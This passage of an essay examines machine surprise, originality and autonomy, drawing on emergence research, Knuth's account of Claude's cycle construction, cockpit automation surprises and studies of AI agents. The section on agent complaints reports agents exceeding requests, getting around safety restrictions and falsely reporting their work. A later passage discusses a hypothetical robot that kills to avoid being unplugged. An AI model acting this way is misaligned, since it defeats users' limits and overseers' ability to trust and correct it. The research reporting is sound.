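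Bayesian surprise measures whether a person changed her mind, but not how much the change matters. Two bits of surprise about restaurant bookings count the same as two bits about whether her closest colleague is honest. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* mentions the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a sphere. Beliefs near the centre support many others, so revising one of them is more surprising. But as Delacroix points out, it is unclear where personal experiences belong in this picture. A person who hears herself sing for the first time might overcome years of self-deprecation while changing very few of her other beliefs.

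The measure also covers only hypotheses that the person had already considered. If the user had assigned zero probability to the agent guessing, no booking could have raised that probability, and her Bayesian surprise would have been zero however astonished she felt. Learning programs have a milder form of this problem. Delacroix describes how, after enough data, a program that learns by Bayesian methods can become so certain of its model that it hardly learns when its surroundings change. Researchers therefore design some programs to always stay a little uncertain.

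### Surprising someone who knows the design

The user's surprise at the booking came partly from not knowing what kind of agent she had. But if Turing was right about the fallacy, a machine should also be able to surprise someone who knows exactly how it works. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) proposes a test that depends on this. Artificial life is the study of lifelike systems that people have built, such as simulated flocks and colonies. Its researchers often called a behaviour "emergent" when it seemed to be more than the sum of its parts, and Ronald and colleagues thought they used the word too freely. They remarked that when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer expects to work overtime to fix it.

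A system passes their emergence test if it meets three conditions:

- Design: somebody has built the system by describing how its parts interact locally.
- Observation: an observer who is fully aware of the design describes what the whole system does over time, in different terms.
- Surprise: it is not obvious to the observer how the local interactions cause the overall behaviour, and so it surprises her.

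One system that passed is Langton's ant, a program that moves an imaginary ant around a grid of black and white squares. When the ant lands on a black square, it paints it white and turns left, and when it lands on a white one, it paints it black and turns right. Although the rules don't specify any pattern, over tens of thousands of moves the ant begins to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction.

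A wall-following robot failed the test. Its designer had given it two simple behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, and Ronald and colleagues judged that anyone who knew this could easily deduce that it would travel alongside a wall.

One example is a 1987 program that simulates a flock of birds. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, steers in their average direction and moves towards their average position. The flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and comes together again. Ronald and colleagues write that the program was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared, but that it arguably no longer qualifies because computer graphics has made the technique so familiar.

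### Surprise that fades

The flocking program did not change between 1987 and 1999. If it was emergent at first but not later, then emergence in this sense depends at least partly on the people watching. Their surprise was real, but describing the program itself requires a property that doesn't disappear when people get used to it.

One candidate is the amount of work it takes to derive the behaviour from the rules. A person who has seen Langton's ant many times is no longer surprised by the highway, but she may still be unable to explain, without running the program, why the rules produce it. The amount of work depends on the rules and on her skill, and watching the ant again doesn't reduce it.

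In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that clears rubbish from office floors at night. In tests, the robot picks up 72% of the items it finds. The customer is delighted, and the engineer is amazed every time she thinks about it, because she can only partly explain how the robot's sensors and motors produce this result. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning one's own surprise birthday party.

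But this engineer expects the robot to clear the floor, and it does, so her Shannon surprise is small and her Bayesian surprise is even smaller. She still can't explain how it does this, which makes the robot opaque to her rather than surprising. Distinguishing opacity from surprise also clarifies Ronald and Sipper's practical advice. They recommend much stricter testing for products built by such methods, because no well-understood theory shows where they will stop working. That is good advice even for a product that has not yet surprised anyone.

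Surprise is also easy to exaggerate afterwards. Ronald and colleagues suggest that a researcher who treats emergence as a departure from her expectations would want to record them before looking at the results. Otherwise, she may report being surprised when she had no particular expectation.

### From surprise to origination

Turing's broadcast suggests the inference that if a machine surprised its maker, it originated something. The best tests of this inference are cases where it is fairly clear what the result came from.

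Lovelace's notes describe astronomers' long calculations of about 295 numbers for irregularities in the moon's motion. Only 101 of these numbers agreed exactly between different calculations, and 14 differed even in sign. Suppose one of the astronomers had built an engine, given it his own method and found that it contradicted his published figure. The result would certainly have surprised him. The engine would have saved him a great deal of work, but it would not have originated anything, because he had supplied both the problem and the method, and it had only carried out the method without his slips.

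A random generator fails the test in another way. If a program that simulates coin tosses prints twenty heads in a row, it will surprise its programmer. The chance of this is about one in a million, which is a Shannon surprise of 20 bits. Any other particular sequence of twenty tosses is just as improbable, but only a few, such as all heads, would make her suspect that the program is broken. If she checks it and finds nothing wrong, the run was a coincidence. She did not choose the sequence, and the program did not produce it in response to a problem.

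These failures suggest that a machine originates a solution only if nobody gave it the method and it found the solution by a process that responds to the problem. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) gives an unusually full record of a case that seems to meet both conditions.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on a problem about a cube of m × m × m points. Three arrows lead from each point, one along each axis, and arrows that would leave the cube re-enter on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had solved this for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, but they had no general rule.

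Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's wording. He told it to write down its progress after every program it ran, reminded it repeatedly, and restarted it when it stopped on errors. Claude tried simple formulas, which failed, and an exhaustive search, which was too slow. It then divided the cube into layers. Random searches found solutions for particular sizes, but after 25 attempts, Claude noted that they could not provide a general construction. On the thirtieth attempt, it returned to one of the solutions from a random search and found that, within each layer, the choice of arrows depended on only one coordinate. This led to a general rule about an hour into the session. Stappers checked the rule for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth then proved that it works for all odd m greater than 1.

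Luck played some part in the result but doesn't explain it. Knuth later found that the smallest cube has 4,554 solutions, and 760 of them extend to every odd size in the way Claude's does. Somebody who already knew how to extend a small solution would have had a one-in-six chance of success by picking one at random. The harder part was finding what form a general rule might take, and Claude's log records how it did that. Claude used established mathematical ideas, as a human mathematician would have.

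It seems fair, then, to say that Claude originated the rule, though not the problem or the proof. The evidence for this is the log, not Knuth's surprise. Knuth opened his account with "Shock! Shock!" and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI, but a reader who had expected Claude to succeed would have just as much reason to credit it with the rule. Knuth had also posed the problem but hadn't made the machine, and nobody recorded what Anthropic's engineers expected. The result didn't change his mind much about the cube either, since Stappers's solutions had already made it very likely that a solution existed for every size above 2.

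The case also shows that Lovelace's first premise is ambiguous. Claude's makers knew how to order its training and the arithmetic it performs, but neither they nor anyone else in the story knew how to order this rule. If "what people know how to order" includes everything that results from operations they set up, the first premise is true of Claude, but the second is false, because the rule did not come from any of them. If the phrase includes only what people know a method for, the second premise is plausible, but the first is false. Lovelace may still have been right about the Analytical Engine, whose users would have had to supply the method.

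Delacroix sets a higher standard for origination. "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made experts reconsider how to play. In her view, the experts originated something by seeing what the move meant, while AlphaGo only picked one of the moves that the rules allow. But a human champion does that too. Her better reason is that originating something requires trying to challenge other people's shared expectations while remaining intelligible to them. Claude's log doesn't establish that Claude tried to do this. However, the standard suits art and politics better than the cube problem, where a short program can check a proposed set of tours without knowing what anyone expected.

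Another result from 2026 did overturn a belief about mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts believed him. An internal model at OpenAI then produced a counterexample. Alon and colleagues traced many of its ideas to earlier work, but considered others new, including its use of number systems of ever higher degree instead of the single simple number system in Erdős's construction.

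A different system later worked on the same problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that over 15 rounds, this system independently arrived at the central structure of the OpenAI solution and produced a 22-page draft. It seems to have done much of the same work, but by then the answer could no longer surprise anyone who had followed the news. The comparison is not quite fair to the OpenAI model, because the people who chose the problem for the second system already knew that the conjecture was false and that an AI model could disprove it.

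## How surprises arise while a machine is in use

Knuth learned of Claude's rule after the work was over, and he could take as long as he liked to check it. Many other surprises come while the machine is in use. A pilot whose aircraft keeps climbing when she expects it to level off has to work out what is happening and respond at the same time.

### How an automation surprise develops

Much of what researchers know about automation surprises comes from studies of airline cockpits. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings studied how pilots worked with autopilots and flight computers that had many modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to its surroundings and its user's input. On a microwave oven, for example, entering 500 might mean five minutes in one mode and 500 watts in another.

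Suppose a pilot tells the autopilot to climb to 10,000 feet and level off. On the way up she adjusts the rate of climb, which makes the autopilot switch to a mode in which it won't level off there. An abbreviation on her display changes, but she is talking to air traffic control and doesn't see it. She carries on as though the aircraft will level off, until it climbs past 10,000 feet.

The pilot is surprised only at the end, although her mental model has been out of date since the autopilot changed mode. Woods and Sarter (1998) report in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that crews generally discovered such mismatches late, from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, and sometimes had too little time to recover.

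The pilot can also cause the mismatch by entering a number that would be right in one mode while the autopilot is in another. This is called a mode error. The pilot adjusting her climb made no such error; her autopilot changed mode indirectly, as a side effect of an instruction about something else. A mode can also change indirectly when the machine's sensors detect a new condition, without any instruction. In these cases, the machine has some autonomy over its mode relative to the pilot.

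Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three things coincide: the machine acts without having just been told to, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A thermostat acts without instructions but doesn't surprise its owner, who understands it and can feel the temperature.

A machine can also surprise its user without changing mode. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may compensate, unnoticed by the pilot, until it reaches the limit of what it can correct. The pilot then has to take over an aircraft that is in much worse trouble than she thought. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examines reports that American pilots submitted to a safety database, and describes cases in which the automation gave an alert, moved the controls unexpectedly or disconnected.

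### Watching pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested pilots on complete simulated flights in an Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of the time. Their paper *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000) reports that mode errors and surprises still occurred on this newer aircraft. Because its automation did more by itself, pilots also had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all.

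A later experiment by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, published in 2007, helps explain why pilots miss the change. Twenty airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour, on a route with several difficult situations involving the automation. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded what they did and tested what they understood about the automation.

The pilots looked at basic information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the labels showing the automation's modes. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had come on, or to notice that the automation had changed mode. In other cases, they looked at the label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

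The pilots' priorities were reasonable, since speed and altitude keep an aircraft in the air. But these readings show a wrong mode only after it has begun to affect the flight, while the mode label can show it earlier. The experiment is good evidence of how experienced pilots come to be surprised, but poor evidence of how often this happens on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose difficult situations.

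### How often it happens

The best figures for ordinary flights come from a survey by Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts, reported in *Automation surprise*. They recruited pilots mainly through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings, and 200 completed the questionnaire. The median respondent had flown 7,500 hours. Respondents described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?"

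Pilots experienced about three such surprises a year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged the aircraft. At these rates, a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses the survey to compare two explanations of why automation surprises pilots. One is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop paying attention. The other is that they are continually trying to make sense of a complicated system, and are surprised when what they see no longer fits their understanding of it.

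De Boer and Dekker argue that the answers support the second explanation. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a large drop. Most (89%) said they had noticed the problem themselves, while an alerting system or a colleague had pointed it out to the rest.

The 89% is weaker evidence than it seems because it relies on pilots remembering times they exclaimed at the automation. A pilot who never realised that the automation had changed mode would have had nothing to report.

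The pilots' explanations are also harder to interpret than De Boer and Dekker suggest. Pilots could choose several causes, and they chose "system malfunction" for 63% of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker take this mostly to mean that the pilot had misunderstood a system that was working properly, because aircraft systems rarely break down. This is plausible, but the pilots didn't say it. De Boer and Dekker also give a figure of 12% for too much trust or complacency, but that is its share of the 315 causes chosen. Pilots chose it for 21% of the 180 surprises, which is the figure to compare with the 63%. Even 21% may be too low, because pilots may be reluctant to call themselves complacent.

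One pilot described an aircraft that could turn back towards the start of an approach when the crew programmed a new one. He knew why it did this but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. His mental model was correct, but he had not thought of the relevant part in time. A single questionnaire item about "lack of knowledge" would not distinguish him from a pilot who had never learned how the system worked.

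### 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon hit a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had been descending at about 3,300 feet per minute, when the approach called for around 800.

The A320's pilots could tell the autopilot how steeply to descend by entering either an angle or a vertical speed. They used the same knob for both and pressed a button to switch between the two modes. In the angle mode, the panel showed a 3.3-degree descent as −3.3. In the vertical-speed mode, it left off the last two zeros, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as −33.

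The consequences of confusing the two are easy to calculate. At a ground speed of 140 knots, which is reasonable for an approach, an aircraft covers about 14,180 feet a minute. At an angle of 3.3 degrees, it therefore descends at

14,180 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet per minute.

A descent at 3,300 feet per minute is four times as fast, at an angle of about 13 degrees. After 45 seconds, the aircraft would be about 1,860 feet lower than the pilots intended.

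The French investigators could not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. They thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or selected the wrong value, and very unlikely that the control panel had failed. Confusing the modes would explain the figure well, since a pilot who entered 33 to mean 3.3 degrees would get 3,300. But the investigators could not ask the pilots what they had meant to enter, because both had died.

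The investigators concluded that the crew had not noticed the descent, whatever its cause. The vertical speed was far too high, the nose was unusually low and the aircraft was accelerating, but the pilots were busy correcting their course and preparing to land. The airline had not installed a system to warn them that they were close to the ground.

If the crew did confuse the modes, the autopilot had very little autonomy relative to them in how fast it descended, because it followed the number they had entered and the mode they had left it in. A machine can therefore do something disastrous that its users did not expect without choosing anything for itself.

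### Searching for mismatches in advance

In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion published a method for finding such mismatches before anyone uses the machine. An analyst lists the machine's states and the events that move it between them. She then writes down, in the same form, the model of the machine that a user would learn from the manual, the training and the display. She also specifies which differences between states matter for the task, because users do not need to follow everything inside the machine.

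The analyst then combines the two models. Each combined state pairs the state the machine is in with the state the user believes it is in. She starts from a pair whose states agree, applies the same events to both models, and follows every pair that can result. If the states in any pair disagree, she has found a way for the machine to mislead its user.

For example, suppose a panel works like the A320's, except that the autopilot returns to vertical-speed mode whenever the pilot selects a new heading, and the manual does not mention this.

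| What the pilot does | What the autopilot is set to | What the pilot believes | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the approach | Vertical speed | Vertical speed | Yes |
| Presses the mode button | Angle | Angle | Yes |
| Selects a new heading | Vertical speed | Angle | No |
| Turns the knob to 33 | 3,300 feet per minute | 3.3 degrees | No |

The models first differ when the pilot selects a new heading, although nothing alarming happens until she turns the knob. Testers who tried only the usual order of actions might never select a heading at that point, but a search of all the pairs would certainly include it.

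Degani and Heymann set three conditions for an adequate user model:

- The user never believes that the machine is in one mode when it is in another.
- The model includes every action of the user's that can change the mode.
- The model includes no change of mode that the machine will not in fact make.

The imaginary manual fails the second condition because it leaves out the effect of selecting a heading, and this causes the first to fail too. It would fail the third if it described the button as working throughout the approach when the button had no effect on the autopilot near the ground.

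A user model can leave out a great deal and still be adequate. Someone who thinks of her washing machine as filling, washing or finished knows nothing about most of its internal steps, but that ignorance never leads her to expect the door to open at the wrong time. So a user can have an adequate model of a machine that is opaque to her in Humphreys's strict sense.

The method can show that a display contains enough information, but not that a busy pilot will take it in. This limitation matters for Strasbourg, where the real panel did show which mode the autopilot was in. The two models agree and the design passes if the analyst assumes that the pilot reads this label, but it fails if she assumes that the pilot goes by the digits alone. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from observability, which concerns how much mental work it takes to understand them.

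The method suits autopilots because engineers can list their states. If an autopilot has 50 relevant states and the user's mental model of it has 10, there are at most 500 pairs, and a computer can quickly check them all. Nobody can write such a list for a large language model. Its next action depends on billions of learned numbers and all the text it has been given, and two requests that mean the same to a user may lead to different actions. The user can't list the states of her own mental model either. She might have only a rough idea of what an agent will do when she asks it to tidy up her calendar.

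An analyst could still apply the method to the ordinary software around the model. An agent may be working, waiting for its user or finished, and it may or may not have permission to act without asking. Engineers can list these states, and users do get them wrong.

### When users cannot tell what an agent is doing

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial AI agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most of the participants used chatbots often, but none had used such an agent before. Each participant did two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were planning a holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Participants said aloud what they thought was happening and what they expected next.

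Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

This resembles what happens in a cockpit when the autopilot changes mode. The agent's state has changed, but the screen does not make this clear, so the user goes on acting as if the agent were still working. A pilot will eventually see the aircraft do something odd, but a user may not be able to tell a frozen agent from one working on a long task, since both can seem to do nothing for minutes at a time.

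Participants also misunderstood whose turn it was. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked them to take over so that they could sign in to Google Slides. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides. One complained that he had given the agent a job and it was "throwing the job back at me". The button's function in the software differed from what he thought it was for, a kind of mismatch that Degani and Heymann's method could find.

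*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) includes such problems in a list of 21 things to consider when designing agents that operate websites and apps. According to the paper, users need to know whether the agent is running, has finished or is waiting for them, and a user who is doing something else needs to be told in a different way from one watching the screen.

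Liang and colleagues checked their list by having 20 people use an "agent" to book holiday rentals or shop online. The "agent" was a researcher replying through a chat window, so the team could include errors, unclear requests and risky purchases. The sessions brought up every consideration on the list and no new ones. This suggests that the list covers what users care about, at least for those tasks. The sessions do not show how often users were surprised, or which design would have surprised them least.

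### When a request leaves room for interpretation

An agent can also surprise a user who can see everything it does. One of Shome and colleagues' participants asked for a slide deck about bats and received pictures with hardly any text. He said the agent seemed to think he was an expert who could talk about the pictures unaided. Showing him that the agent was working normally would not have helped, because he was surprised by how it interpreted his request.

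Liang and colleagues distinguish several ways a request can be unclear. The user may make a mistake, leave out something the agent needs, or refer to something that matches several items on the screen. If she tells a shopping agent to buy "the blue one" and the page shows three blue jackets, the agent has to choose one or ask.

The user may not know that she has left anything out. As another participant in the study by Shome and colleagues put it, "[the agent] doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". A third was annoyed that an agent planning a trip had not asked whether the room should have one bed or two, or overlook the pool or the plaza. The participant may have thought these preferences too obvious to mention, or may have become aware of them only after seeing the agent's choice.

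Pleasant surprises arise in the same way. One participant thought she would have to supply material for her slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself. Others cautiously asked for only the first step of a task, and the agent treated that step as the whole task.

All of these surprises come from open delegation. The user could prevent them by specifying more, but only if she thinks of the right details beforehand.

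### When an agent goes beyond the request

Some agents also do things that the user ruled out or reasonably thought were not part of the task. In one example from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted an agent only to recommend changes to a document, but the agent began rewriting it.

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. In 4,367 of the posts, they found 6,623 complaints from users about how agents had carried out tasks. They sorted the complaints into 23 types, using both human reading and an AI model. In 7.5% of the complaints, the agent had done work outside the task, and in 4.2% it had taken a consequential step without asking. In 1.3%, it had got around a security or safety restriction to keep working.

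These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, so they do not show how often agents overstep. People are more likely to post about something dramatic than about an email that is slightly too long. Programmers also dominate the eight communities. Finally, a complaint does not always involve surprise, since a user may complain about an agent's flattery after coming to expect it.

There is no sharp boundary between overstepping and interpreting a vague request. If a programmer asks an agent to fix an error and it also tidies up the surrounding code, one programmer will find it thorough and another will find it meddlesome. But the difference matters when the user has stated a limit. If she told the agent not to rewrite a document, she did not leave that decision to it, so asking her for more complete instructions is no remedy.

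Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who often delegated work to agents, using short descriptions of five types of these failures. For each type, between 14 and 17 people said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

Participants generally expected the types they considered more serious to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability. They rated getting around security restrictions among the most serious and least noticeable types, and an agent asking for permission too often among the least serious. They were judging written descriptions, so the study does not measure what they would notice at work. The result still makes sense, because a user can see a needless question immediately but may have to look through a long record to find a step the agent should not have taken.

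This also makes it difficult to count such surprises by asking users. Only 5 of 17 participants said they had experienced an agent getting around a restriction, but it may have happened to others without their finding out. Users may also fail to recall surprises they did notice. Before reading any descriptions, 73 participants tried to recall a failure of their own, and only 36 described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it said they had experienced it.

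### Do better users get fewer surprises?

User error or poor training may partly explain automation surprises. Both pilots at Strasbourg were new to the A320, each with fewer than 200 hours on it. A crew that had used its two descent modes hundreds of times might have noticed the wrong one sooner. The people in Shome and colleagues' study were all new to agents, and would probably have learned after a few weeks what the request to take over meant.

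Experience does not seem to remove the problem. Sarter and Woods found in two earlier studies that pilots became proficient in the standard operations of their flight computer through training and then flying. But even pilots with considerable experience had trouble following what the computer was doing in certain situations, and had gaps in their understanding of how it worked.

In another study, researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which an aircraft's automation had behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, between 19% and 86% of the explanations were complete and correct, and the pilots did worse as the automation became more complex. How well they did was not related to their flying experience, their experience with automation, or the source of their training.

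These results suggest that routine flying teaches pilots mainly about routine situations. A pilot who has seen the autopilot level off many times has learned very little about the rare combination of settings that prevents it from doing so. More training in rare situations would probably help, but airlines have limited time for it. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building a system that took more time to learn than the airline had for training. Another said that pilots learned a set of basic modes in training and the rest on the job.

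The evidence about agents is less clear. The participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey used agents a great deal, and about half of their 365 ratings were of failures they had experienced themselves. They rated these failures as easier to notice than those they only thought plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but it may equally be that people know they have experienced a failure only if it was easy to notice.

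Woods and Sarter point out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. The user's mistake is therefore only half of the explanation. If the A320's autopilot had accepted only angles, no pilot could have confused an angle with a vertical speed. Whatever blame the user deserves, a designer can often prevent the error more reliably than the user can.

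### Better displays and previews

Perhaps these surprises are just a result of bad displays, since designers can prevent so many of them. After the crash, Airbus changed the A320's panel to show vertical speed with all four digits. A pilot who expects to see −3.3 is much more likely to notice −3300 than −33. The change was cheap and left the autopilot as capable and independent as before.

Woods and Sarter's more general example is the moving map, which shows where the aircraft is and where the automation will take it. A pilot can see at a glance if the planned route turns the wrong way, without interpreting abbreviations. Woods and Sarter recommend displays that emphasise changes, show what will happen next and make anything abnormal stand out. They admit this is much harder to do for climbs and descents.

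Adding an indicator for every known problem would not work, because pilots would have even more to look at. A simple alarm often goes off too early or too late, and one that sounds whenever the automation is active soon becomes a nuisance. As a flight gets into more trouble, its crew needs the display more but also has more information to deal with, so a display that takes effort to read becomes less useful.

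Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, describe a model of shared control based on riding a horse. The rider can hold the reins loosely on a familiar path and tighten them if the horse goes wrong. Horse and rider communicate constantly through small movements. An autopilot that silently corrects for ice until it can no longer compensate gives its pilot no such feedback. If its display showed how much it was correcting, the pilot could take more control sooner.

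For AI agents, a preview can partly serve the purpose of the moving map. Mittal and colleagues suggest letting users see a trial run of a consequential or unclear task before the agent carries it out. This should be good at preventing surprises caused by vague requests. The man who wanted slides about bats could have seen from an outline that there would be no text, and the traveller could have changed the room before the agent booked it.

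Previews offer much less protection against an agent that departs from what it has shown. In 11.5% of the complaints Mittal and colleagues found, the agent had deviated from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3%, it had given a false account of what it had done. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files when it had not properly updated one of them. Relying on the agent's own plan and report would have made a user more confident, and therefore more surprised by the outcome.

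Users also disagree about how much they want to see. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants wanted regular updates, while others wanted only the finished result. Both groups found the agents' logs hard to read because important steps were mixed in with trivial ones in the same format. In Woods and Sarter's terms, showing every action makes the data available but doesn't make the agent much more observable. Users who see a preview before every small task may also stop reading the previews, as can happen with requests for approval.

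None of the three studies of agents compared users with and without previews, so it is unclear how many surprises previews would prevent. The case for showing users what an agent has changed is stronger, because this does not depend on the agent's description of its work. After an agent overstepped, one programmer in Mittal and colleagues' survey stopped trusting its summaries and began comparing the code from before and after every task. He could still find surprises this way, but he would find them before using the code.

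## Why relative autonomy is not full autonomy

A programmer may call an AI agent fully autonomous after it rewrites a document that she only asked it to check. The agent has settled something she wanted to settle herself, so it is autonomous relative to her in that respect. "Fully autonomous" is a much stronger description, and people use it to make at least five different claims:

- No human acts while the machine does its task.
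- The machine sets its own goals.
- The machine gives itself the laws it acts on, in the sense of the philosopher Immanuel Kant.
- Nobody retains authority over the machine.
- Technology as a whole has escaped human direction.

A machine can be autonomous relative to its user without any of these being true.

### Five larger claims

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, imagine a program that buys shares in the best available company, by criteria its designers have fixed. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks its user to choose. Although she acts during the task, the program is autonomous relative to her in working out which companies are tied, from data she may never have seen. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help while it runs, but it has no autonomy because its programmer settled every step beforehand.

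Johnson and Verdicchio also describe a robot that moves around several gardens, checks how dry the soil is and waters it where needed. The owners can't say which garden it will visit next. But people gave it the goal of keeping the soil moist, and it cannot replace that goal.

Autonomy in Kant's sense requires more than setting goals. It is the capacity to "give oneself the law", which *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) explains as deciding by oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. The paper mentions a model of autonomous agents that set and maintain their own agenda of goals. However, these agents choose their goals by a fixed order of preferences, so whoever supplied that order ultimately determines the goals. Similarly, a chess program may decide to attack on one side of the board and abandon the attack three moves later without ever reconsidering its goal of winning.

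*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines autonomy in terms of authority. An agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, where a mandate is a revocable authorisation for the agent to act on someone's behalf. Otherwise it is delegated. A self-driving car is delegated as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if she doesn't know why it changes lanes when it does.

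Ferreira's definition concerns what an agent is entitled to do, not what anyone can make it do. He distinguishes authority from ownership, so an autonomous agent may still have an owner who can shut it down. One of his examples is a program that plays a game against itself. By this definition, a harmless program on a student's laptop can be autonomous, and a powerful agent that ignores its instructions is still delegated. Ferreira offers the definition as a way to classify agents and reports no experiments.

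The claim that technology as a whole has escaped human direction is about how societies adopt technology, not about any particular machine. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that people always adopt the most efficient method available, so that they in effect have no choice of method and society has to adapt. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took seriously the idea that societies drift into changes nobody chose and that people adjust their goals to fit the means they happen to have, but he did not conclude that machines had acquired a will of their own.

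A town's residents may have no control over the routes of its delivery robots, but its council could still ban the robots next month. Conversely, every farmer in a district may have perfect control of her tractor but be unable to afford to farm without one. Ellul's worry would then apply to the district, even though no tractor would be autonomous relative to its driver.

### The people behind the machine

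Johnson and Verdicchio think that calling machines autonomous misleads the public, who take the word to mean something like free will. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A machine's autonomy consists in settling its course of action while it runs, in response to its surroundings and without human intervention.
2. Such a machine is hard to predict mainly because people do not know what input it will receive.
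3. Its sensors, moving parts and program limit what it can do, even if it learns.
4. People choose those limits, and people decide to build the machine, launch it and monitor it.

They conclude that the designers control the machine's behaviour and that fear of uncontrollable AI is misdirected. They call overlooking these people and their decisions "sociotechnical blindness".

The third premise is easy to accept for a robot vacuum cleaner, because we can be confident that it won't fly even if we can't predict its exact path. Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter, which learned racial slurs from other users but did not learn to use internet banking. They also discuss a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills a person who tries to unplug it, so that it can keep playing. They reply that the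 robot could do this only if somebody had given it something like an arm that can hold a knife, and its software could control the arm.

This premise is much less reassuring about current AI agents. An agent that can write and run programs also has limits, but within them it can do nearly everything a person could do with the same computer. Johnson and Verdicchio allow that a machine may acquire an instruction through learning rather than from a programmer, so a maker who has never written a harmful instruction can't infer that her machine will never carry one out.

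The fourth premise doesn't establish that people control machines. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that people are always involved in what machines do, but a person can be involved in something and have very little control over it. If someone releases rabbits on an island, the rabbits are there because of her decision, but she doesn't control where they dig.

The historian David Mindell reached a similar view by studying machines that work in extreme places, such as the deep sea and space. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he rejects three myths: that machines progress steadily from human operation through remote control to full autonomy, that they replace people one for one, and that they can operate entirely on their own. A robot submarine exploring the seabed depends on its engineers' plans and assumptions, and on people to launch it, recover it and use what it finds. But the crew of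 the ship above may be unable to influence its route for several hours. The submarine is autonomous relative to them in that respect, which is consistent with Mindell's argument.

### No fully autonomous soldiers

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, wrote in *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012) that the true value of autonomous systems lies in extending human capability, not in replacing people directly. In a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the Board also declared that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is.

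The Board reasoned that a military mission consists of many functions, often with several running at once. People and computers can divide the work differently for each function, and they can change the division during the mission. A drone might hold its altitude by itself while an operator aims its camera, and later she might hand over the camera and control the altitude herself. So no single level of autonomy, including "full", describes the whole drone.

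Even so, the Board thought the Department was making too little use of autonomy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. The Board also stressed that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". This is a weak requirement, because a commander who reads a report the next morning supervises a drone at some level, even though she could not have influenced anything it did overnight.

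Bradshaw and colleagues took the Board's report as the occasion for their seven myths. Besides the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels of it are a useful guide for designers, they reject the following:

- Autonomy is a component that engineers can install in a machine.
- "Autonomous systems" are in fact autonomous.
- A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to work with people.
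- A machine simply replaces or multiplies human work.
- Full autonomy is both possible and always desirable.

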